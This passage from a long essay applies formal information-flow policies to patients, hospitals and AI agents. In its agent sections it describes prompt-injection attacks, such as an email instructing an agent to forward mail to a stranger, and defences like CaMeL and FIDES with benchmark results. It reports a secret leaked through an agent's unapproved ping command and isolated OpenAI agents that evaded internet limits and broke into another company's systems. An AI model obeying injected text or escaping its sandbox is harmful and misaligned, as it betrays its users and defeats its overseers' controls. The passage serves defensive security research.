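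### Infiltration, exfiltration and living bodies

Davidad's post doesn't mention Critch's formulas, but his argument implies that infiltration is zero for a machine that computes its next state and its outputs only from its present state and its inputs. Anyone who knows V, A and P can already calculate V′ and A′, so learning E adds nothing. Exfiltration has no equivalent guarantee, because a processor can execute correctly and still give off heat and noise.

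The guarantee holds only while the machine works correctly. Davidad acknowledges that an attacker can open the computer and attach electrodes to its memory, which would be infiltration in Critch's sense. Determinism can stop a program from learning about the world, but it doesn't protect the program from outside interference.

None of this carries over to a patient's body. A computer can ignore small disturbances because its circuits treat a slightly wrong voltage as the nearest 0 or 1, so a warmer room doesn't change a calculation unless the heat causes an error. The body also corrects some disturbances, such as small changes in temperature, but caffeine, fever and low blood sugar affect how a person thinks without first reaching her as information. Nobody could check that her brain was executing correctly either, because no specification says what it should compute next.

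A body's boundary can only be more or less sealed, both against what leaves and against what enters. Closing the door of a hospital room reduces what a visitor in the corridor can overhear, and a thicker door reduces it further, but someone with a better microphone may still hear something. A rule about what may leave the patient therefore needs a tolerance, as noninterference did. A rule about what may enter her needs other units, such as the dose of a drug or the loudness of a noise, because a single bit of input, such as whether she is given a sedative, can determine whether she falls asleep.

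## Enforcing the rules on AI agents: measured results

Engineers can come close to having a single component check everything that reaches an AI agent, which is not possible for a person. These agents are language models connected to tools, such as programs that read email or make payments. The model affects the outside world only by requesting tool calls, and the surrounding program can check each request before carrying it out. In Critch's terms, the tools' results are the agent's perceptions, and the calls are its actions.

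Agents also face attacks in both directions, so they are the best available test of rules about what may enter and what may leave. The usual attack is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email containing an instruction to forward the top message in the user's mailbox to a stranger. The instruction enters through the agent's perceptions and the message leaves through its actions, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. As with the patient's forged letter, protection requires rules about sources and recipients.

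### A planner that doesn't read the mail

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A *quarantined* model with no tools reads untrusted text, while another model, which never sees that text, plans and uses tools. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL (by Debenedetti and colleagues) and FIDES (by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft), build on this idea.

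CaMeL, as Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe it, works as follows:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a program before it has seen any data.
2. As the program runs, the quarantined model extracts whatever the program needs from untrusted text.
3. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the system checks these records against that tool's policy.

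CaMeL calls the records "capabilities", but they work more like labels than like the unforgeable tickets of an object-capability system.

A hostile email can't add a step to a finished program. But the planner can't change its plan because of a harmless email either. FIDES is more flexible. Suppose a user asks it to look for a meeting request in her last three emails and, if there is one, to put the meeting in her calendar:

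1. The planner calls the tool that reads email.
2. FIDES labels the emails untrusted, stores them in a variable and tells the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner has the quarantined model say whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
4. The planner looks at this answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the date and time in another variable.
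5. The planner requests a calendar entry with the contents of that variable, and FIDES checks the labels before making the call.

FIDES has two basic policies, which apply the Biba and Bell–LaPadula rules to tool calls. A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The yes-or-no answer in the example is untrusted, so the first policy has to make an exception for it.

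The planner may also open a variable and read the emails itself. Its *context* (everything the model has been given to read) then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks any further consequential calls. Biba's low-water-mark policy locked the patient out of her consent form in the same way.

### Two emails with different readers

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how the rule about recipients works without any attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with some unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to know them. Each email's label lists its permitted readers, which here are its sender and recipient. Anything the agent writes after reading both emails could depend on both, so only people on both lists may read it:

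{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent must therefore ask before sending its reply to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply without asking.

The labels don't depend on the reply's content, so a note that only thanked Marco would need approval too. Alex is also an odd person to ask for that approval. Under Myers and Liskov's model, the decision could be Priya's, but the label {Alex} doesn't record who imposed which restriction, so the system asks Alex, its user.

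### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks planted in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested several agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded, but none succeeded when label checks ran before each tool call, whether or not the agent also hid untrusted text in variables. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without attacks.

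| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Costa and colleagues stopped every attack in the benchmark, but they had marked a type of data as untrusted if any of those attacks used it. This makes the result less impressive, because outside a benchmark someone has to label the data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

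We learn more from the experiment about which tasks an agent can still complete under the rules. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the tasks that plain label checks had blocked, except in travel, where the checks blocked little and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. FIDES did better there with o1, a stronger reasoning model, completing 68% of the travel tasks. But a better model can't recover every task, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Strict integrity similarly stopped the surgeon from listening to her patient.

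CaMeL seems to involve a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but did not stop every attack.

Newer models resist the standard attacks without these defences. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), none of 20 banking attacks succeeded against Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash, even with no defence. A strict list of permitted payments only made the models less useful, cutting the share of ordinary tasks they completed from 100% to 80%. But Fable 5 completed none of its assigned tasks while under attack, so an attacker could still stop it from working. Resisting a well-known attack also doesn't show that a model will resist a new one. Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

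### How often a person has to approve

When a call is blocked, the system can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. Each approval is a form of downgrading. Approving a payment endorses the untrusted text that led to it, and approving the reply to Marco declassifies any of Priya's figures it contains.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label checks. They compared agents that could never ask for permission with undefended agents that never needed it. In practice, many products already ask the user to approve every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted approvals. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and has to give a reason before it opens a variable. These are their results on AgentDojo with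 GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed with approvals | Total approvals in those tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, user approves every consequential action | 72% | 52 | 35% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 72% | 40 | 43% |
| FIDES | 79% | 41 | 57% |
| PRUDENTIA | 80% | 7 | 73% |

The ordinary agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while PRUDENTIA needed about one for every eleven. But the improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed 24 approvals and FIDES needed 8, although PRUDENTIA completed somewhat more tasks.

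PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar option for declassification, so the user has to approve each release of private information separately, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

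The researchers assumed that the user would agree to every request in a task that succeeded, so the experiment measured how often people would have to decide, not how well. Fewer requests should help, since people who see too many start approving them without reading. But one careless endorsement of a hostile to-do list would let all ten actions through. The exception in robust declassification was for information that a trusted party had checked, and clicking to approve a request doesn't show that the user has checked it.

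### Agents that remember

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can't safely lower its level as Bell's programs did, but its notes can keep their labels. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the danger remains for as long as the agent keeps the note.

The SPA system writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. It stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of it. It also labels the branches of a plan, which covers implicit flows of the kind Denning described.

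FIDES doesn't cover implicit flows, so an agent that has read a patient's diagnosis could reveal something about it through the length of the absence it books. Costa and colleagues accepted such leaks because full noninterference would in effect ban every publicly visible call after the agent had read anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that FIDES's guarantee is weakest where data can act as instructions, as text does for a language model.

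Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into two to five separate requests.

| Test | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks | Successful attacks without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests with memory | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. In the single-request test, the label checks prevented only four more of the 949 attempts and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. But the test barely covered the danger that SPA was designed for, so it may understate the checks' value. Even when Girrens and Wang let later planners read the stored text itself, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, so they concluded that this kind of attack is a weak test of delayed injection.

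### Why labels pile up

The main technical obstacle is that no code shows which parts of its context a language model used to produce an output. When an ordinary program adds two numbers, its code shows which inputs affect the result, but a language model processes everything in its context together. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the label of every input. Denning's join then combines those labels into one at least as restrictive as each of them, as it did for the hospital's rota. Security researchers call this build-up of restrictions *label creep*.

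In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many of these labels are unnecessary. In calls to language models in open-source programs, 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Their tool estimates which inputs matter from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, the tool removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels.

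The same figures imply that about seven in eight labels were correct, so even perfect tracking would remove only about one in eight from a typical call. That reduction could still add up over a long task. The 1% is also an average over calls like those Xu and colleagues used to calibrate the tool, and an attacker has a strong incentive to write something unusual.

Designers can also slow label creep by changing how agents are connected. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents working through random tasks of 20 tool calls, with no language model and no declassification. Any agent that received sensitive information kept the sensitive label, even if it only passed a message on. The study measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

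With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points, compared with letting agents contact each other directly whenever the task required it. A ring of agents raised it by about three. Across nine arrangements, the share fell almost consistently as direct connections became denser (a rank correlation of −0.96). Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But direct connections take a lot of work to monitor, since five fully connected agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. Label creep continued even in the best arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that agents also need a way to declassify information.

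### Who grants the exceptions

Users grant some exceptions, and developers grant others in advance when they write the policies. One method is to limit the form of an answer. FIDES, for example, lets the planner see a yes or no from untrusted emails. A yes or no can't contain hidden instructions, but it can still do harm, as in Gligor's cheque-printing example. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their experiments, so their results don't show how well it works.

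A policy can also take the agent's recent history into account. Microsoft gives a sample policy for posting to a chat channel:

- If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, the message goes out, even to people who aren't on its list of readers.
- Otherwise, the system compares the channel's members with the list. If some aren't on it, the system tells the user who they are and asks whether to send the message.

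This is robust declassification, because an attacker can't cause a release without the user's approval. The first rule assumes that an agent does what its user wants unless someone has interfered with it. But Costa and colleagues point out that models sometimes misunderstand their users even when there is no attack. An agent that misreads a request could therefore post Priya's figures to the whole company without breaking the policy.

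The labels also depend on somebody's judgement. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, worked with Microsoft to label everything from private repositories as trusted and everything from public ones as untrusted. This default is reasonable, but an employee who pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository unintentionally marks it as trusted.

### Labelled data and mediated tools

The trial supports the general claim that a rule can protect an agent without relying on the agent's judgement, because the policy check returns the same result whether or not the hostile email has fooled the model. Most of the difficulty comes from exceptions, as davidad expected when he described the overzealous boundary-protector.

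The result also depends partly on the agent's surroundings. An email comes with a list of recipients, unlike a remark over lunch. A policy must also be able to refer to the agent's tools. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". If an agent works by clicking and typing, a rule about clicks is useless, because the same click can send a message or close a window.

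Mediation also has to be complete, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two cases in which it wasn't. Claude Code, a programming agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running *ping*, which checks whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could leak a secret by having the agent put it in the address it looked up. In an incident at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared service for downloading software. They also used it to get around limits on their internet access, and then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

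A person can copy some of this design. The patient could ask a friend to open her post and tell her only whether the hospital has changed the date of her operation. But the friend has to be someone who won't be fooled by a forged letter. And if the patient reads the forged letter herself, she can't clear it from her memory the way an agent can start again with an empty context.

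## Writing the policy for people and institutions

An AI agent comes with a list of tools, and the emails it reads come with senders and recipients. Anyone who writes a policy for a patient or a hospital has to supply the equivalent. No single source lists everything that is needed, but the models described so far take most or all of these four things as given:

| What the policy needs | Why a check depends on it |
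|---|---|
| A fixed set of domains | The policy states which domains may affect or inform which others |
| One domain for every action | To test for interference, a checker deletes one domain's actions and compares the results |
| Defined observations for each domain | A leak is a difference in what some domain observes |
| An owner for each piece of information | Somebody needs the authority to permit exceptions |

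### A patient

The obvious domain for a patient is her body, but her body changes. If her domain is whatever lies inside her skin, she loses her say over a tumour once a surgeon removes it and it becomes a laboratory specimen. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, objects more generally that stable Markov blankets don't fit living things, because living things continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries.

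A policy writer can add a rule for when tissue, an implant or a fetus joins or leaves the domain, but people will disagree about it. In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. He also asked how much of a toxin one person may give another, since people breathe out carbon dioxide and serve one another alcohol.

An action is hard to assign to one domain when somebody else prompted it. Suppose weeks of advertisements for a miracle cure lead the patient to cancel her operation. If the cancellation counts as her action, the policy doesn't protect her from manipulation. If it counts as the advertiser's, the hospital could disregard any decision that others had talked her into, including her consent to the operation, which the surgeon recommended. It seems safer to treat the cancellation as hers and write a separate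 rule about what advertisers may do.

Observations are harder still to specify. A colleague may smell disinfectant on her coat, or hear from a neighbour that an ambulance came. A policy that leaves out smell permits everything people can infer from it, but if the policy includes smell, she may violate it herself by coming straight from the clinic to work. Gossip is easier to model because it has a speaker and a listener but, like the clerk's remark over lunch, it counts only if the model includes it.

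People also disagree about whether reading someone's face is a violation, though few would want a rule against noticing smiles. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* describes a buyer who notices from a smile that the seller of a used computer is pleased with the price, and pushes it lower. The post treats this as crossing the seller's boundary. Under Critch's definition, the answer depends on whether the smile was an action or a leak, as with the poker player's blush.

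### A hospital

Hospital staff often hold more than one role. *Boundaries* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a woman with HIV who was both a nurse and a patient at a Finnish hospital. The hospital's controls didn't stop her colleagues from opening her medical record, and its logs couldn't show who had opened it. Word of her condition spread, and the hospital did not renew her contract. The European Court of Human Rights held that staff who are not involved in a patient's care must be unable to open that patient's electronic record.

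If each role is a domain, a nurse can have one set of permissions as a nurse and another as a patient. But she has only one memory, so she remembers in one role what she read in the other. If each person is a domain, the policy tracks what she knows, but it doesn't distinguish between opening a file for work and opening it out of curiosity. A hospital therefore needs to record both the person and the role.

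A system can't reliably attribute actions to individual people when they share a login. Anderson (1996), in *Security in Clinical Information Systems*, mentions wards where all staff use one password or leave a terminal logged on as the consultant. He knew of a psychiatric patient who had used a ward terminal to alter prescriptions "with murderous intent". If the terminal were logged on as the consultant, such a change would appear in the log under the consultant's name.

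An outsider can learn from observing that information is missing. Doctors in the Netherlands removed patients' records from their computers after a cancer diagnosis, so insurers and pension funds knew that a blank record probably meant cancer.

Ownership determines who decides what is sensitive. Britain's Department of Health once proposed putting records of sexually transmitted diseases at a level like Secret, ordinary records at Confidential, and prescriptions at Restricted. A prescription for HIV drugs would have belonged at both the top and the bottom level. Anderson thought the patient should decide, because an AIDS campaigner might publish his HIV status while a Jehovah's Witness might be deeply ashamed of a blood transfusion. But some records have more than one subject, such as a birth record, which contains the mother's health information as well as the child's.

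### Objections to drawing the line

Some researchers doubt that anyone can define the domains mathematically. The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries at which participants had not agreed on what "system" or "dynamics" meant, and read the same symbols as referring to different mathematical objects. It recommends that the organisers of the next workshop fix the meanings of such words in advance, so that participants can debate what "boundary violation" means instead of the words needed to define it.

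Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made a more specific objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model of the world has one variable for each small region of space at each moment. A grasshopper may jump left or right, depending on what it senses. As *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* explains, there are then two ways to choose a set of regions, and neither works:

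- If the set covers both possible jumps, it includes empty air.
- If it covers only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper, it leaves out the grasshopper after the jump.

Finding out which way the grasshopper jumped doesn't help, because a Markov blanket describes the whole model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Giving the grasshopper its own variable, wherever it goes, would require someone to locate the agent first, so the blanket would no longer be needed to find it.

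Demski later withdrew his endorsement of the post. A commenter had pointed out that a blanket can be any quantity that makes inside and outside independent, not only a set of variables from the original model. One example is the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski accepted that he had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. He still thought that dropping this assumption was a drawback, because Critch needs causal relations to distinguish inputs from outputs. The commenter conceded that the simplest version lacks an account of where the agent is.

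A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* raised a similar problem, which is that when an animal moves, its relationship to its surroundings changes, so the variables in its Markov blanket change too. Another commenter replied that a good model of a grasshopper treats its position as one of its properties, like its hunger, so a jump changes that property but not the boundary. The post's author then asked how an AI system would find such properties.

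The question of how to identify agents is more serious for a machine that has to discover them in raw physics than for a hospital, which gives each patient an identifying wristband. A policy writer can therefore accept most of Demski's original argument and still use boundaries, provided that people identify the agents.

### Piercing a boundary as a prediction error

Davidad's answer also relies on an abstract model. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, he wrote that boundaries divide up a causal model that simplifies the physical world, not physical space itself. To test whether an action pierces a boundary, one compares two such models. Both divide the world into the same parts, but only the second allows influences to cross the boundary directly:

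excess error = prediction error of the model with the boundary − prediction error of the best model that allows crossings

An action pierces the boundary if it makes the excess error larger than it would otherwise have been.

Suppose the model with the boundary assigns a 1% chance to a poker player falling asleep during a game. Someone drugs her drink, and she falls asleep. A model that lets the drink affect her directly would have assigned this a 99% chance. Davidad named no measure of error, but a common one is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to what happened. The errors are then 6.64 and 0.01 bits, so the excess is about 6.6 bits. Without the sedative, both models would have correctly predicted that she would stay awake, so the excess would have been close to zero.

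This test avoids one fault in Critch's measure, which fell to zero if every drink contained the sedative. Davidad's test would still detect the drugging, as long as the model with the boundary describes how people behave when nobody drugs them. The result therefore depends on what the model treats as normal, as his answers to a commenter's seven test cases show:

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
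|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech arrives through the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all their sources of food | Almost surely not | Separate goals must cover food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | An omission has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can normally walk out to the street |
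| Giving them food they would have bought | Probably not | They can refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade that they will accept because of an advertisement | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it |
| Showing them that advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the influence is of a normal kind |

Davidad added that if the person in the house was already effectively a prisoner, adding more concrete would cause no further error. He also called advertising a weak point of the concept, since existing advertisements are "already pretty bad" but count as normal. He suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all as one remedy.

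Another commenter argued that every definition of a membrane faces a dilemma. If the membrane is narrow, someone can easily describe a way to torture the agent without piercing it. If it covers everything that matters to the agent, other people cross it all the time, and only implied consent distinguishes good crossings from bad. The commenter gave no general proof, but the table supports the first half, because starving someone doesn't count as piercing the membrane. Viruses illustrate the second half, because a cell lets in some of them much as it lets in nutrients. A third commenter couldn't distinguish the two without mentioning what the cell would prefer.

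Philosophers have had a related dispute about the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who uses Markov blankets to describe living things. Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this literature confuses a tool for statistical inference with a physical boundary. One reply, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

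Miyazono pointed out that culture, local law and custom determine where property and a town's authority begin and end, so these boundaries vary widely. He saw this as an advantage because engineers could build AI systems to respect boundaries that the law already protects. On that view, a policy writer should start with existing written rules for particular settings.

### The Chinese Wall

A financial analyst who knows one oil company's plans should not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this professional rule into a formal one. They group files into company datasets, and group the datasets of competing companies into *conflict-of-interest classes*. For a file f, let company(f) be its dataset and class(f) its class. An analyst may open f only if, for every file g that the analyst has already opened:

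class(g) ≠ class(f) or company(g) = company(f)

A new analyst may open anything. Once she has read about Oil Company A, she may read about Bank A but never about Oil Company B. Bell–LaPadula labels can't fully express this restriction, because it depends on what she has already read rather than on a clearance set in advance. If a colleague falls ill and the manager wants her to take over his files, her label doesn't show whether she has read about a competitor.

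To cover people with several roles, Brewer and Nash insisted that the rule apply to each person rather than to each pair of a person and a program. Otherwise, an analyst could read about both oil companies by using two programs.

A second rule stops analysts from passing information on through shared files. An analyst may write to a company's dataset only if she can't read confidential information about any other company. An analyst who has read confidential information about both Oil Company A and Bank A therefore can't write to either dataset. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this rule allows very little writing and proposed a version that builds more walls as information spreads.

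The policy also affects staffing. A firm with five car companies in one class needs at least five analysts. If all five choose to read about Oil Company A, none of them may read about Oil Company B.

Brewer and Nash let the firm decide which companies compete. They exempted information disguised so that nobody can identify the company, and assumed such disguise is possible. Their rule counts only what an analyst has opened on the computer, so it doesn't cover anything she hears from a friend at a competing company.

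### The clinical records policy

In the mid-1990s the British government planned a national network for health records. The British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, asked Ross Anderson for a security policy, and he wrote one with nine principles. Each record has an access control list, which names the people who may read it and add to it. A patient usually has several records, such as a general one for the whole practice and a separate one about depression for her own doctor. The seventh principle governs copying between them:

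information from record A may go into record B if and only if everyone on B's list is also on A's list

The general record's list might be {patient, doctor, nurse}, and the depression record's list might be {patient, doctor}. The doctor may then copy a blood pressure reading from the general record into the depression record, but may not copy a note about depression into the general record.

Other principles give one clinician responsibility for each record. Only she may change its access list, and she may add only other health professionals. She must tell the patient about every addition. She must also get his consent, except in an emergency or where the law provides otherwise. Notification can reveal fraud that other checks miss. Suppose someone bribes a hospital employee to request a record by claiming that the patient has arrived unconscious. A doctor who calls the hospital back will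 reach the same employee, but the patient will later get a letter about the supposed emergency and can see that the claim was false.

Insurers and employers can't be on a list. If the law lets them have information, they get it on paper.

Anderson didn't decide whether a general record should show that a more secret one exists. A visible mark invites guesses, as the blank Dutch records did, but without one a doctor may miss something important. He also set aside the rules for unconscious patients. He kept the release of anonymous data outside the policy, treating it as a deliberate act for which a clinician is responsible. In *An Update on the BMA Security Policy*, he concluded that the remaining hard problems were "unavoidably political".

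Hospitals needed a coarser version of the policy. According to *Boundaries*, one hospital's system let a ward nurse see the records of everyone who had been on her ward in the previous 90 days. Anderson judged that such rules lost some detail but matched what hospitals do and worked well. By contrast, an attempt to write a policy for a single lifelong record per patient produced more than 60 rules and became unmanageable.

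### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more general approach in 2004, which she called *contextual integrity*. She argued that people object to a flow of information only when it breaks the norms of the setting in which they shared it. A patient expects her surgeon to discuss her tumour with another doctor but not with her employer.

Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum put this into formal logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). Each message has a sender, a recipient, a person it is about and a type of information. Positive norms permit messages, and negative norms impose conditions on them. A message is acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and it meets every negative norm that applies. One of their negative norms comes from the US health privacy rules:

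if a hospital sends a patient psychotherapy notes about that patient, a psychiatrist must already have approved the disclosure

This approach covers the clerk's remark over lunch, provided someone records it as a message. The clerk is the sender, the employer is the recipient, the patient is the subject, and the information is a diagnosis. If the only relevant positive norm lets insurers confirm dates of absence, the remark is a violation, even though the clerk was entitled to know the diagnosis.

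Somebody has to supply the norms for the logic and decide which setting a conversation belongs to, which roles the speakers have in it, and what information a vague answer or a raised eyebrow conveys. Existing norms can also be bad. Nissenbaum presumes that they are justified but allows moral argument to override them. If employers in some town have always heard about their workers' illnesses, the practice will pass the formal check until somebody changes the norm.

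### What an institution can check

A policy is easier to write for institutions than for individuals, because institutions already run partly on explicit procedures. Clark and Wilson took their rules from bookkeeping, and Brewer and Nash took theirs from financial firms. In Britain, the Chinese Wall requirements had the force of law, and following them gave firms a defence against certain criminal charges. Anderson's policy applies to any system that handles records, even one made up of thousands of clerks moving paper.

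An auditor can also check the rules quoted from these three policies even though a person has only one history, because a single log is enough to find a forbidden file access, a forbidden copy or a missing approval. So the reply that parts of an institution can be checked seems correct for its records and formal decisions, but it doesn't extend to what staff say in the corridor or infer from a file they were allowed to open.

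Even for records, a correct check is useful only if the institution has chosen a sensible policy and wants to enforce it. *Boundaries* describes a national programme in England that gave hospital staff access according to their role and their relationship to the patient. The system applied its rules correctly, but receptionists could read psychiatrists' notes because these were in the same record as the appointments they needed to see. Patients were supposed to be able to seal parts of their records, but the suppliers never built that feature.

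The British campaign group medConfidential wants patients to be able to see who has opened their records. Anderson expected this to deter most abuse even if only a few hundred thousand of the tens of millions of patients ever looked. Patients can check the names without a formal model because they know who has treated them and can spot a name that shouldn't be there.
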